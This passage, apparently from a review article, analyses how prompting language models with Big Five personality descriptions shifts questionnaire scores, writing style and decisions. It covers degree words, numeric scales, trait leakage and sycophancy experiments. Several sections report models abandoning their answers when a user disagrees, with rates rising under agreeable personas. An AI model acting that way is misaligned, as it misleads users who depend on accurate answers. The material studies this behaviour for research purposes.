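ρ = cov(R(x), R(y)) / (σ_R(x) · σ_R(y))

The other is the gap between the median scores at level 1 and level 9, which can be at most 4 points. In eleven of the twelve models, ρ averaged at least 0.80 over the five traits. The gaps varied far more, as these seven models show:

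| Model | Average ρ | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | at least 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 |

The largest and smallest versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google model family from 2022, have almost the same ρ, but the large one's scores cover nearly twice the range. This is possible because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. A model that scores 2.6 at level 1, 2.7 at level 2 and so on up to 3.4 at level 9 gets a ρ of 1, even though it never sounds like an introvert or an extravert. A model whose scores climb from 1 to 5 in steps of half a point gets the same ρ.

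Mistral 7B Instruct is close to that case. Its median extraversion score was 2.32 at the lowest level and 3.10 at the highest. Llama 2-Chat 7B was the only model to fall below 0.80, yet its scores moved twice as far as Mistral's. Its scores followed the prompted levels less consistently partly because it hardly responded to neuroticism prompts, with medians of 2.97 at the lowest level and 3.50 at the highest.

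A reliable order is still useful because a developer can run all nine prompts on a model, record the scores and choose the level that gives the desired score. This works only within the model's range, which can be lopsided. GPT-4o mini's openness score fell to 1.10 at the lowest level but reached only 3.38 at the highest, so it could play a very conventional character but not a very imaginative one.

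The requested levels also correlated with the personality that software detected in social media posts written by four of the models, so the evidence doesn't come only from the questionnaire. Fitz and colleagues found that later models, such as GPT-4.1, respond to the same adjectives.

### How much "a bit" changes

The nine-level scale relies on "a bit" producing a small change. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) tested degree words on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with a one-line prompt that described an assistant with the trait. It used the Big Five questions from TRAIT, whose scores run from 0 to 100.

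| Trait | No personality prompt | "a bit" | No degree word | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 39.1 | 55.9 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Extraversion | 18.3 | 71.9 | 78.4 | 89.8 |
| Agreeableness | 66.6 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Neuroticism | 32.4 | 86.0 | 93.9 | 97.3 |

"A bit" produced 75% of the change in extraversion that "very" did, 83% of the change in neuroticism and 89% of the change in agreeableness, so most of the effect came from mentioning the trait at all. But for openness and conscientiousness, "very" produced slightly lower scores than "a bit".

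The test probably exaggerates the effect of "a bit". Every TRAIT question has two answers that indicate a high level of the trait, and a slightly extraverted person might well choose the milder one most of the time. The score measures how often the model picks either of them, so it can approach 100 even if the answers are mild. A five-point questionnaire separates degrees better, but it is no better at showing how a "very" extraverted assistant would come across in conversation.

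Dai and colleagues also tried to set a trait's strength without degree words. In their main method, a language model rewrites a character profile for up to 25 rounds, guided by the scores of earlier versions. Scores for openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose steadily, so stopping early should give a milder personality. Agreeableness and conscientiousness levelled off too soon for this to work well.

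Stopping early also changes who the character is, so a developer who wanted the same person with a little less openness would get a different person. After six rounds, the narrator of a sampled openness profile found purpose in a community garden. After 24 rounds, the narrator was leading a mural project in an Indian village.

### Numbers instead of degree words

A number looks more precise than "a bit". In August 2025 Cho and Cheong introduced Big5-Scaler, a prompt that gives a definition of each trait, a description of typical behaviour and a value on a scale whose maximum is 10, 25, 50 or 100. A line for extraversion might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

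> Extraversion is the tendency to be outgoing, energetic and assertive. People high in it seek company and speak up in groups. Your extraversion is 7 out of 10.

To test numeric trait settings, Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 in steps of 10 on the 100-point scale and held the other four at 50. Three open models answered the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. The Pearson correlation between the requested value and the test score was above 0.85 in most cases. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, did best with the shortest prompt, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 on the IPIP-NEO.

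Llama 3 8B was much less reliable. With the same short prompt, its openness correlation was 0.49 on the BFI and −0.24 on the IPIP-NEO. With a longer prompt that described narrower facets, the openness correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.89, but the conscientiousness correlation on the IPIP-NEO fell to 0.03. Cho and Cheong's conclusion that their method generalises across models and questionnaires is fair for Phi-4 and the Mistral model they used, but not for Llama.

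Even a correlation near 1 shows only that larger numbers give higher scores along a roughly straight line. The numbers are calibrated if a request for 70 out of 100 also produces a score of 70, which is 3.8 on a five-point questionnaire. Suppose a model's score is always

score = 40 + 0.2 × request

on the 100-point scale. The correlation is exactly 1, yet a request for 0 gives 40 and a request for 100 gives 60. The usual measure of such misses is the root mean squared error over the n requests:

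RMSE = √( Σ (score − request)² / n )

For requests from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, this model has an RMSE of about 25 points. *FATE-5* therefore tests the two properties separately, using a correlation for order and the RMSE over 25 random profiles for calibration.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) instead checks whether a score taken from the target model's internal activations rises in a straight line with the prompted intensity of a trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten short system prompts for each of ten intensity levels. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the score that a straight line explains. R² would also be 1 for the badly calibrated model above, so it tests even spacing, not calibration.

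Cho and Cheong's calibration results are poor. They had 17 graduate students take the 120-item IPIP-NEO, put each student's five scores into a prompt, and gave the resulting agent the same questionnaire. The RMSE between the students' and agents' scores was about 1.8 for all three models, compared with about 2.0 for random profiles. They present this as a partial success.

The figure of 2.0 matches the RMSE for pairs of whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 5, so the errors are probably in points on the questionnaire's scale. An agent that scored 3 on every trait would be at most 2 points from any student. Its RMSE would reach 1.8 only if nearly all the students' scores were close to 1 or 5, which is very unlikely for averages over 24 items. The personalised agents therefore probably resembled the students less than this agent would have. Such a large error alongside such high correlations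 may come from a systematic problem, such as a mismatch between the students' five-point scores and the scale in the prompt.

The choice of scale also matters. Cho and Cheong created 50 agents with random profiles for each combination of model, prompt and scale, and the 10-point scale gave the smallest errors in most cases, perhaps because models have seen "7 out of 10" in many more contexts than "17 out of 25". These models aren't precise enough to match a value such as 63 out of 100. Developers who need exact values may have to train a component, as in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), where a trained prefix passes five continuous trait scores to the model.

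### Intensity control over sixteen traits

In June 2025, Chittem and colleagues published Specific Attribute Control (SAC), which combines numbers with adjectives. It covers 16 narrower traits, each with five levels, and has separate adjectives for every level. Level 5 of warmth includes "deeply empathetic", level 3 includes "friendly", and level 1 includes "mildly warm". The bottom of this scale is therefore a weak form of the trait, whereas level 1 on the nine-level scale would be "extremely unkind".

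A SAC prompt defines the trait, states the requested level and lists the adjectives for all five levels. It then asks a question that combines an everyday action with one of five aspects of intensity: how often the model would do it, how deeply it would be involved, how easily it would be prompted to act, how much effort it would make and how willing it would be. For example, the answers to "How often do you cheer people up?" range from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time").

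Chittem and colleagues set each of the 16 traits to levels 1, 3 and 5 and measured all 16 traits each time. With five aspects and three actions per trait, each model answered 16 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 16 = 11,520 questions. In GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the target trait fell below its default at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. These results support control at three ordered levels. The researchers didn't test levels 2 and 4, though they describe the control as continuous.

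The requested level and the answers use the same numbers, which is a serious weakness. The prompt tells the model to operate at 5 and then asks for a number from 1 to 5, so the model can succeed by repeating the number without using the meaning of "warm". The drop at level 1 makes this explanation more likely, because a "mildly warm" person still cheers people up now and then, and a model that followed the adjectives would have little reason to give a very low answer. Labelling the answers with letters in a random order would show whether the model is copying the number or following the adjectives.

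The default scores also depend on the format. On an ordinary questionnaire in the same study, Claude scored 1.5 for distrust and GPT-4o scored 2.0 for anxiety. In SAC's format, with no level requested, both scores were 3.8. The neutral version of the prompt names and defines the trait, which may be enough to change the answers. "Above the default" can therefore mean different things depending on how the questions are asked.

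### Setting five traits at once

A realistic character needs a full personality profile. In their second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set each of the five traits to either "extremely low" or "extremely high" in every prompt. That gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles and, with the 50 biographies, 1,600 prompts. For each trait, they compared the median score under the 800 prompts that set it low with the median under the 800 that set it high.

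| Model | Average gap, one trait at a time | Average gap, all five together |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.21 |

Setting all five traits in one prompt weakened control over every model's personality somewhat, and the small models lost most of it. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. Someone reading the model's answers in the second case would hardly notice whether the prompt had set agreeableness high or low.

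One might blame this on traits affecting each other, but that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the agreeableness score were simply

A = a + b·x + L

where x is the requested level of agreeableness, b is its effect and L is the combined influence of the other four traits. The 32 profiles are balanced, so the other traits have the same mixture of high and low settings whether x is low or high. L then has the same distribution in both halves, and the gap between the medians depends only on b. Interference of this kind would make individual profiles less accurate without narrowing the gap.

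The gap can still narrow near the ends of the scale, because other traits can raise a score of 1.1 but can't lower it much. That may account for part of the loss in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. It doesn't explain the loss in Flan-PaLM 8B, whose scores had plenty of room to move in both directions. In that model, the words for agreeableness must have had less effect when words for four other traits surrounded them. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity to handle so much personality information at once.

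Some requests failed altogether in joint prompts, which set several traits at once. When asked for the lowest level of neuroticism, Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median score of 1.70 if the prompt set only that trait, but 3.79 in the joint prompts. A joint prompt can contain up to 52 adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", and perhaps that alone makes it read like a description of somebody unstable.

Extraversion was the easiest trait to control in combination, with a gap of 3.44 on Flan-PaLM 62B and 3.34 on GPT-4o. Conscientiousness had the smallest gap on both models, although Serapio-García and colleagues describe openness as the hardest trait to control. The experiment used only extreme settings, so it doesn't show how well a model handles the moderate mixtures of traits that most real characters have.

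Cho and Cheong did use mixed values, in conversations between two agents with random profiles. Three language models then judged, for each trait, which agent had more of it or whether the two were similar. They were right 35 to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The task is hard because random profiles are often close together, but the signal is still very weak compared with the high correlations on the questionnaires.

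### Trait leakage

Trait leakage is a change in a trait that the prompt did not target. It was substantial in Jiang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments. The table gives the scores for extraversion and three other traits under two prompts that targeted only extraversion.

| Trait | No personality prompt | "You are an extraversive person" | P² description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (target) | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
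| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.29 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 1.42 | 1.58 |

P² raised extraversion by 0.58. It also raised conscientiousness and agreeableness by 0.71 each and lowered neuroticism by 1.54, so all three untargeted traits moved further than the target. Prompting with only the trait name shifted untargeted traits even more for the same gain in extraversion, an advantage for P² that the target scores alone don't show.

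The Big Five are not completely independent in people. Extraverts tend to be a little less neurotic, for example, and a model that has learned this pattern might reproduce it. The size of the effect rules this out as the main cause. If r is the correlation between the two traits and s is how much each varies from person to person, the expected change in neuroticism is

ΔN = r · (s_N / s_E) · ΔE

The two traits vary by similar amounts, so a change of −1.54 in one for a rise of 0.58 in extraversion would require an r of about −2.7, and a correlation can't be lower than −1. Extraversion started at 4.00, one point below the maximum, so the questionnaire may not have captured all of its increase. But even if it had risen by that full point, r would have to be −1.54.

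A general bias towards desirable answers fits the results better, because all three traits moved in the more desirable direction. Even the prompt "You are a neurotic person" raised GPT-3.5's conscientiousness and agreeableness scores. Neurotic people tend to be somewhat less conscientious and agreeable than others, so a model that copied human correlations should have scored lower on both.

More recent models have a similar tendency. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, political views or personality, and looked for changes in characteristics that the persona didn't mention. Unless the persona suggested otherwise, the models came across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open.

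Stereotypes could override this default. A "sad" persona was more introverted, less conscientious and less open than a "happy" one, and economically right-wing and authoritarian personas were less agreeable than their opposites. Among six occupations, only the economist was introverted. None of these prompts mentioned the Big Five traits that changed, so a developer who assigns a job title is also setting a personality.

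Imprecise wording adds to the problem. The P² description of an extravert begins with "very friendly", which describes agreeableness at least as well. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly list "friendly" and "cheerful" under extraversion, although the similar adjectives "kind" and "happy" mark agreeableness and low neuroticism. This overlap could explain why an extraversion prompt raises agreeableness and lowers neuroticism. It doesn't explain the gain in conscientiousness, since being outgoing or talkative doesn't suggest being organized.

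Leakage was milder in the nine-level experiment. When the prompts targeted other traits, the openness scores of one 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM model stayed near 3.00. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved the most, though less than when the prompt targeted them. Testing many levels helps to identify the cause of leakage. A general pull towards desirable answers should shift an untargeted trait by about the same amount at every level, whereas overlapping adjectives or learned correlations should make it rise or fall as the requested level changes. P² was tested at only one strength in each direction, so these two kinds of effect can't be separated in its scores.

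Chittem and colleagues interpret leakage more favourably. In their experiment, raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust, and raising emotional stability lowered anxiety, which they take as a sign that models have internalised a coherent personality structure. But in the SAC prompt, they told the models that adjusting one trait may affect others "depending on their nature", then asked how a second trait would look at the new level of the first. The models roughly followed the prompt, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen without the hint.

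One way to reduce leakage is to specify the other traits as well, for example by adding that an extraverted character is "neither organized nor disorganized". This weakens control over each trait, but some traits are affected more than others. When the prompt set all five traits, GPT-4o's extraversion gap shrank only from 3.88 to 3.34, but its conscientiousness gap shrank from 3.62 to 2.20. It may be better to add only the one or two traits that leak most in the model being used, and to check their scores again afterwards.

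## Whether prompted personality changes behaviour

A questionnaire can be a poor test of a personality prompt. A model told that it is talkative can score 5 on the BFI's "talkative" item just by repeating its prompt, even if its replies get no longer.

Using different words in the prompt and the test only partly removes this circularity. A model trained on human writing can work out that kind people rarely admit to insulting others, so the word "kind" in the prompt may be enough for it to answer a whole set of items. Adding more questionnaires doesn't help much either. Serapio-García and colleagues compared their models' personality scores with 11 further tests and found, for example, that higher agreeableness went with lower aggression in the larger models, as it does in people. They recognised that this agreement could be "common method bias", where two tests agree because both are questionnaires.

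The prompt influences the answers and the behaviour separately:

prompt → questionnaire answers

prompt → behaviour

A prompt that strongly changes a model's answers may not strongly change its behaviour, so researchers have to measure the behaviour itself. The results depend a lot on whether they measure writing style, decisions or task performance.

### Writing style

The most favourable results are for writing style. Serapio-García and colleagues reused the 2,250 profiles from their nine-level experiment and had the largest model from each of four families write up to 1.125 million social media status updates. They then rated the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text. The table gives the rank correlation between the requested level of each trait and the level the tool detected.

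| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | **0.68** |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | **0.78** |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | **0.81** |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 | **0.82** |

A profile's score on the IPIP-NEO questionnaire also correlated with the rating of its posts, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the questionnaire predicts a model's writing better than it predicts a person's.

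That comparison favours the models, because the prompts run from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative" while most people are somewhere near the middle. A wider range of personalities raises a correlation even if the test is no more accurate. Suppose the questionnaire and the posts both reflect a trait with variance V, and each adds its own random error with variance N. The correlation between them is then

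r = V / (V + N)

For people, an r of 0.38 implies that N is 1.63 times V. Doubling the spread of the trait makes V four times as large, which raises r to 4 / (4 + 1.63) = 0.71. A group of people with twice the usual spread of personalities would therefore have about the same r as the models.

The posts also repeat some of the prompt's vocabulary. "Depressed", "nervous", "stressed" and "sad" were among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's highly neurotic posts, and the first two are adjectives from the prompt. Readers in the vignette study may have relied on similar clues. People mostly write status updates about themselves, so a post about feeling nervous is a free-form version of agreeing with a questionnaire item. Such posts are good enough for a developer who wants a chatbot to sound cheerful or anxious, but they are weak evidence about what the chatbot would decide.

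These correlations compare different prompts on the same model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared different models. It reports a gap between their self-reports on statements about chatbot habits, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language", and their behaviour in 2,500 written responses. A questionnaire may track what a prompt changes in one model but still poorly predict how two models differ.

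### Sycophancy and risk-taking

The evidence on choices is much less favourable. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, either an agreeable persona or one with strong self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They wrote each persona in three styles taken from earlier research. The models then filled in questionnaires and did one of two tasks:

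- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer. It then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer.
- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards bring rewards and others bring penalties.

In people, agreeableness goes with more sycophancy and self-regulation with less risk-taking. Han and colleagues tested for these effects by working backwards, using a model's score to predict whether the persona was in its prompt:

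log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b·z + controls

Here p is the probability that the persona was present and z is the score in standard deviations. A large b means the score strongly predicts the persona. In the paper's highlighted example, b was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, b was 0.03 (p-value 0.67), so the same increase multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

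Across the three styles, b ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for the questionnaire and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. For coefficients as small as those for sycophancy, b is close to the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, so 0.32 would be about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on behaviour was small and unreliable, but not always zero, since at least one of the sycophancy results was statistically significant.

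The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style (b between −0.14 and 0.20). It raised self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9), but traits leaked again, as it raised conscientiousness even more (4.2 to 4.8) and lowered agreeableness and openness.

Han and colleagues also compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on every scale except agreeableness. The paper reports the three trait differences as about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, but these figures come from the same kind of regression and therefore measure odds. The direction of the differences is still relevant to the sycophancy result, because an instruction-tuned model is already fairly agreeable before it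 is given an agreeable persona.

The default profiles didn't predict behaviour well either. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Broad traits and single acts

One reply is that people might fail this test too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out that correlations between a broad human trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. If such a link is causal, the expected change in behaviour is

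change in behaviour = r × change in trait

with both changes in standard deviations. A persona that raised agreeableness by one standard deviation would then raise sycophancy by at most about 0.2, which is within the range that Han and colleagues found. A persona that raised it by three standard deviations could produce a change of 0.6, and the experiment should have detected that. The reply therefore makes the sycophancy result less surprising, but it works only if the persona's real effect on the trait was modest.

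Kocielnik and colleagues tested the idea with a more specific questionnaire. It follows the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, social pressure and perceived control shape an intention, which leads to an act. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. The researchers gave 11 models this questionnaire, the Big Five and four tasks, and varied the system prompt and the randomness of the output to get about 54 runs per model and task. The table shows how well the specific questionnaire predicted behaviour when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation and when they were not.

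| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to what researchers find for human intentions. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25, because models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show it too.

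Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. Their best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only three of the 88 individual correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Correlations between people's trait scores and single acts can be this low too, so the result fits the reply from psychology. It also means a Big Five score is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular model will be sycophantic.

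The sycophancy row suggests that the questionnaire itself worked as a prompt. A model that has just rated its intention to go along with others starts the task with that text in its context, and it tends to act accordingly without being told to. In separate conversations, its self-reports stayed fairly similar (0.59), but its behaviour in one was no longer related to its behaviour in the other (−0.02). Overall, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour.

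Kocielnik and colleagues then tried to stabilise the models with 30 personas, which were short character descriptions from an existing collection that didn't request particular traits. With a persona, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour still didn't reliably match them. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and no clear link appeared in any of the other nine models.

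The personas may have changed behaviour even if the correlation between self-reports and behaviour is low. If every persona made a model much more cautious by the same amount, its self-reports couldn't predict differences in caution between personas, because there would be none.

### How far decisions move towards the requested trait

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on behaviour more directly. They wrote 11 small decision tasks, each for one facet of a Big Five trait. The model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explains its decision in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the decision and explanation together from 1 to 5, and a further step adjusts the scores to the human distribution.

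Yang and colleagues kept only tasks whose results in people correlated with the facet they were meant to measure. In groups of 47 or 94 participants, the correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These are higher than the usual 0.20, partly because the researchers rewrote failed tasks over three rounds of testing. The tasks are therefore more likely than the card game or the moral dilemmas to reveal the effect of a prompted trait.

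Researchers gave 14 models personas with a target score of 4 for a high trait and 2 for a low one. In 12 of the models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's self-reports missed the target by 0.12 points on average, and its decisions missed by 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.31 and 0.54.

The distances show that the personas changed decisions in every model. For any default score between 2 and 4, the distances to 2 and to 4 add up to 2, so a model that ignored its personas would miss by at least 1 point on average. The actual averages for decisions were between 0.32 and 0.92. The next table compares each model's distance under the persona with the distance its default decisions would have had, calculated from its published scores.

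| Model | High target: default | High target: persona | Low target: default | Low target: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.40 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.93 |

At the low end, all 14 models came closer to the target, most of them by a lot. At the high end, ten came closer, some only barely, and four ended up further away. Some models may have overshot the high target, since a model that scores 4.7 misses a target of 4 by 0.7 even though it moved in the requested direction. Still, the pattern suggests that testing only the high end, as the test with the agreeable persona did, can miss much of a prompt's effect.

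The explanations are a weakness of the method. A model can write that it chose a low number because it is an anxious person, and the judge takes that into account, so the method is partly circular, as questionnaires are. If this inflated the measured effect on decisions, the real gap between self-reports and decisions is larger than the published one.

Yang and colleagues also tried to close the gap between self-reports and decisions with in-character reasoning. Before deciding, the model answered three questions about what its traits were, which of them the situation involved and how it should act to stay consistent. This reduced the squared difference between self-reports and decisions in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, the three questions reduced the difference by 0.42 and a simple reminder of the persona reduced it by 0.33, while ordinary chain-of-thought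 prompting increased it slightly. A reminder therefore gives most of the benefit for far fewer tokens. However, the experiment used a single run per model, and a model whose decisions match its self-report may still not show the requested trait.

### Task performance

A personality prompt can also change how well a model performs tasks. Fitz and colleagues put their adjective prompts in the system prompt and gave five models standard multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and one part of ETHICS tests everyday moral judgement. Prompting for low conscientiousness had the largest effect. For each model, the table gives the conscientiousness score on the IPIP-NEO with the low-conscientiousness prompt, then the percentage of correct answers without a personality prompt and with that prompt.

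| Model | Questionnaire score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ETHICS (everyday morality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.10 | 84.6 → 67.8 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 71.4 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.02 | 77.8 → 69.8 | 71.5 → 43.3 | 67.0 → 45.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 | 63.5 → 58.9 | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.0 → 51.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.05 | 89.0 → 86.3 | 77.2 → 65.0 | 64.9 → 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.27 | 89.4 → 88.3 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 71.5 → 67.0 |

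The five models score as almost equally careless on the questionnaire, but GPT-4.1 lost 17 points on MMLU while DeepSeek-V3 lost one. Someone with only the questionnaire scores could not tell which model would give wrong answers. Fitz and colleagues write that GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 all lost 20 to 40 points on safety tests, but their figures show that Llama 4 never lost more than about 12.

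With high conscientiousness, MMLU scores fell slightly in all five models, by 0.1 to 1.9 points, rather than showing a matching improvement. This makes sense because a model can play a careless person by leaving out things it knows, but telling it to be "thorough" doesn't give it new knowledge.

Two other effects were consistent across the five models. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 9 points. Low agreeableness lowered scores for everyday morality by 20 to 32 points, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 5 points in every model except Llama 3 8B. Some combinations of unfavourable traits also hurt moral judgement much more than knowledge. The agreeableness result is weak evidence of a deep link between personality and ethics, because the prompt for low agreeableness includes "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", and a model that then picks the immoral answer is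 doing little more than following its instructions.

Some changes in behaviour may have nothing to do with the prompted trait. A prompt that set all five traits to a medium level raised TruthfulQA scores in every model, by 2 to 12 points. Comparing high, medium and low versions of the same prompt is therefore safer than comparing one of them with no prompt.

### Conflicting results on sycophancy

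Fitz and colleagues also measured sycophancy, and at first sight their results contradict those of Han and colleagues. The model answers a factual question, the user rejects the answer, and the researchers count how often the model changes it. These are the percentages at different levels of agreeableness:

| Model | No personality prompt | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
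| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 |

The percentage falls from high to low agreeableness in every model, and in Llama 3 70B it falls from 93% to 6%, so agreeableness clearly affects this behaviour. But Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default, which corresponds to the first two columns. With the agreeable persona, two models changed their answers more often than by default, one did so less often and two stayed about the same. The average change across models like these would be close to zero, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The tasks also differ, and there is less reason to keep a first choice in a moral dilemma that has no correct answer.

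Traits other than agreeableness also affected how often the models changed their answers. Low openness sharply reduced changes in all five models, as one might expect. With low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 98.8% of the time, perhaps because that prompt includes the adjective "extremely unsure". Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, since a model should change an answer that was wrong.

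### When the prompt describes the behaviour

The words of a personality prompt relate more directly to some behaviours than to others, which probably explains much of the difference between its effects on style, choices and performance. A reply contains hundreds of words, and a trait adjective can make related words more likely in every sentence. A decision may come down to one number or letter, and the model has to infer what an agreeable person would choose and overcome any training that already favours a particular choice. On a knowledge test, a trait matters only if the model interprets it as calling for worse answers.

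Experiments with games give some evidence that prompted personality changes behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues induced Big Five personalities in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agreeableness could lead all three models to cooperate. Cooperation is almost part of the meaning of "agreeable", so the models had little to infer from the prompt.

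The effect was weaker for a trait less obviously connected to the behaviour. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash received Big Five scores and moved around a simulated space, where they could cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Neuroticism correlated at −0.23 with cooperation, which is about as strong as correlations between a trait and a single act get in people. But the neurotic agents withdrew from the others, whereas neurotic human players tended to switch strategies often.

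The largest change in choices came from a prompt that didn't use the Big Five. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B personas that stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The model then played 120 rounds of a foraging game with nine locations. Locations further out offered more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. In the second half of these rounds, risk-averse agents chose location 3.1 on average, neutral agents 4.5, and risk-seeking agents 7.2. The predator caught the risk-averse agents in 15% of rounds and the risk-seeking agents in 58%.

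The gap between the two extremes is about three times the standard deviation among the 764 people who played the same game. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the 12 models in which Han and colleagues found no overall effect of self-regulation on risk-taking, so the different result is more likely due to the persona or the game than to the model. The risk persona is close to a direct instruction, so its effect is weak evidence that the model has a personality. The persona is still a better starting point than "You are a conscientious person" for a developer who needs an agent to make cautious decisions.

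## How results vary with wording, model and length of conversation

Many of the scores reported so far come from one wording of a prompt, one model and a very short exchange. A developer will usually reword the prompt, eventually switch to a newer model and let users talk for as long as they like. Each of these changes can shift a score as much as switching prompting methods does.

### Six wordings of the same description

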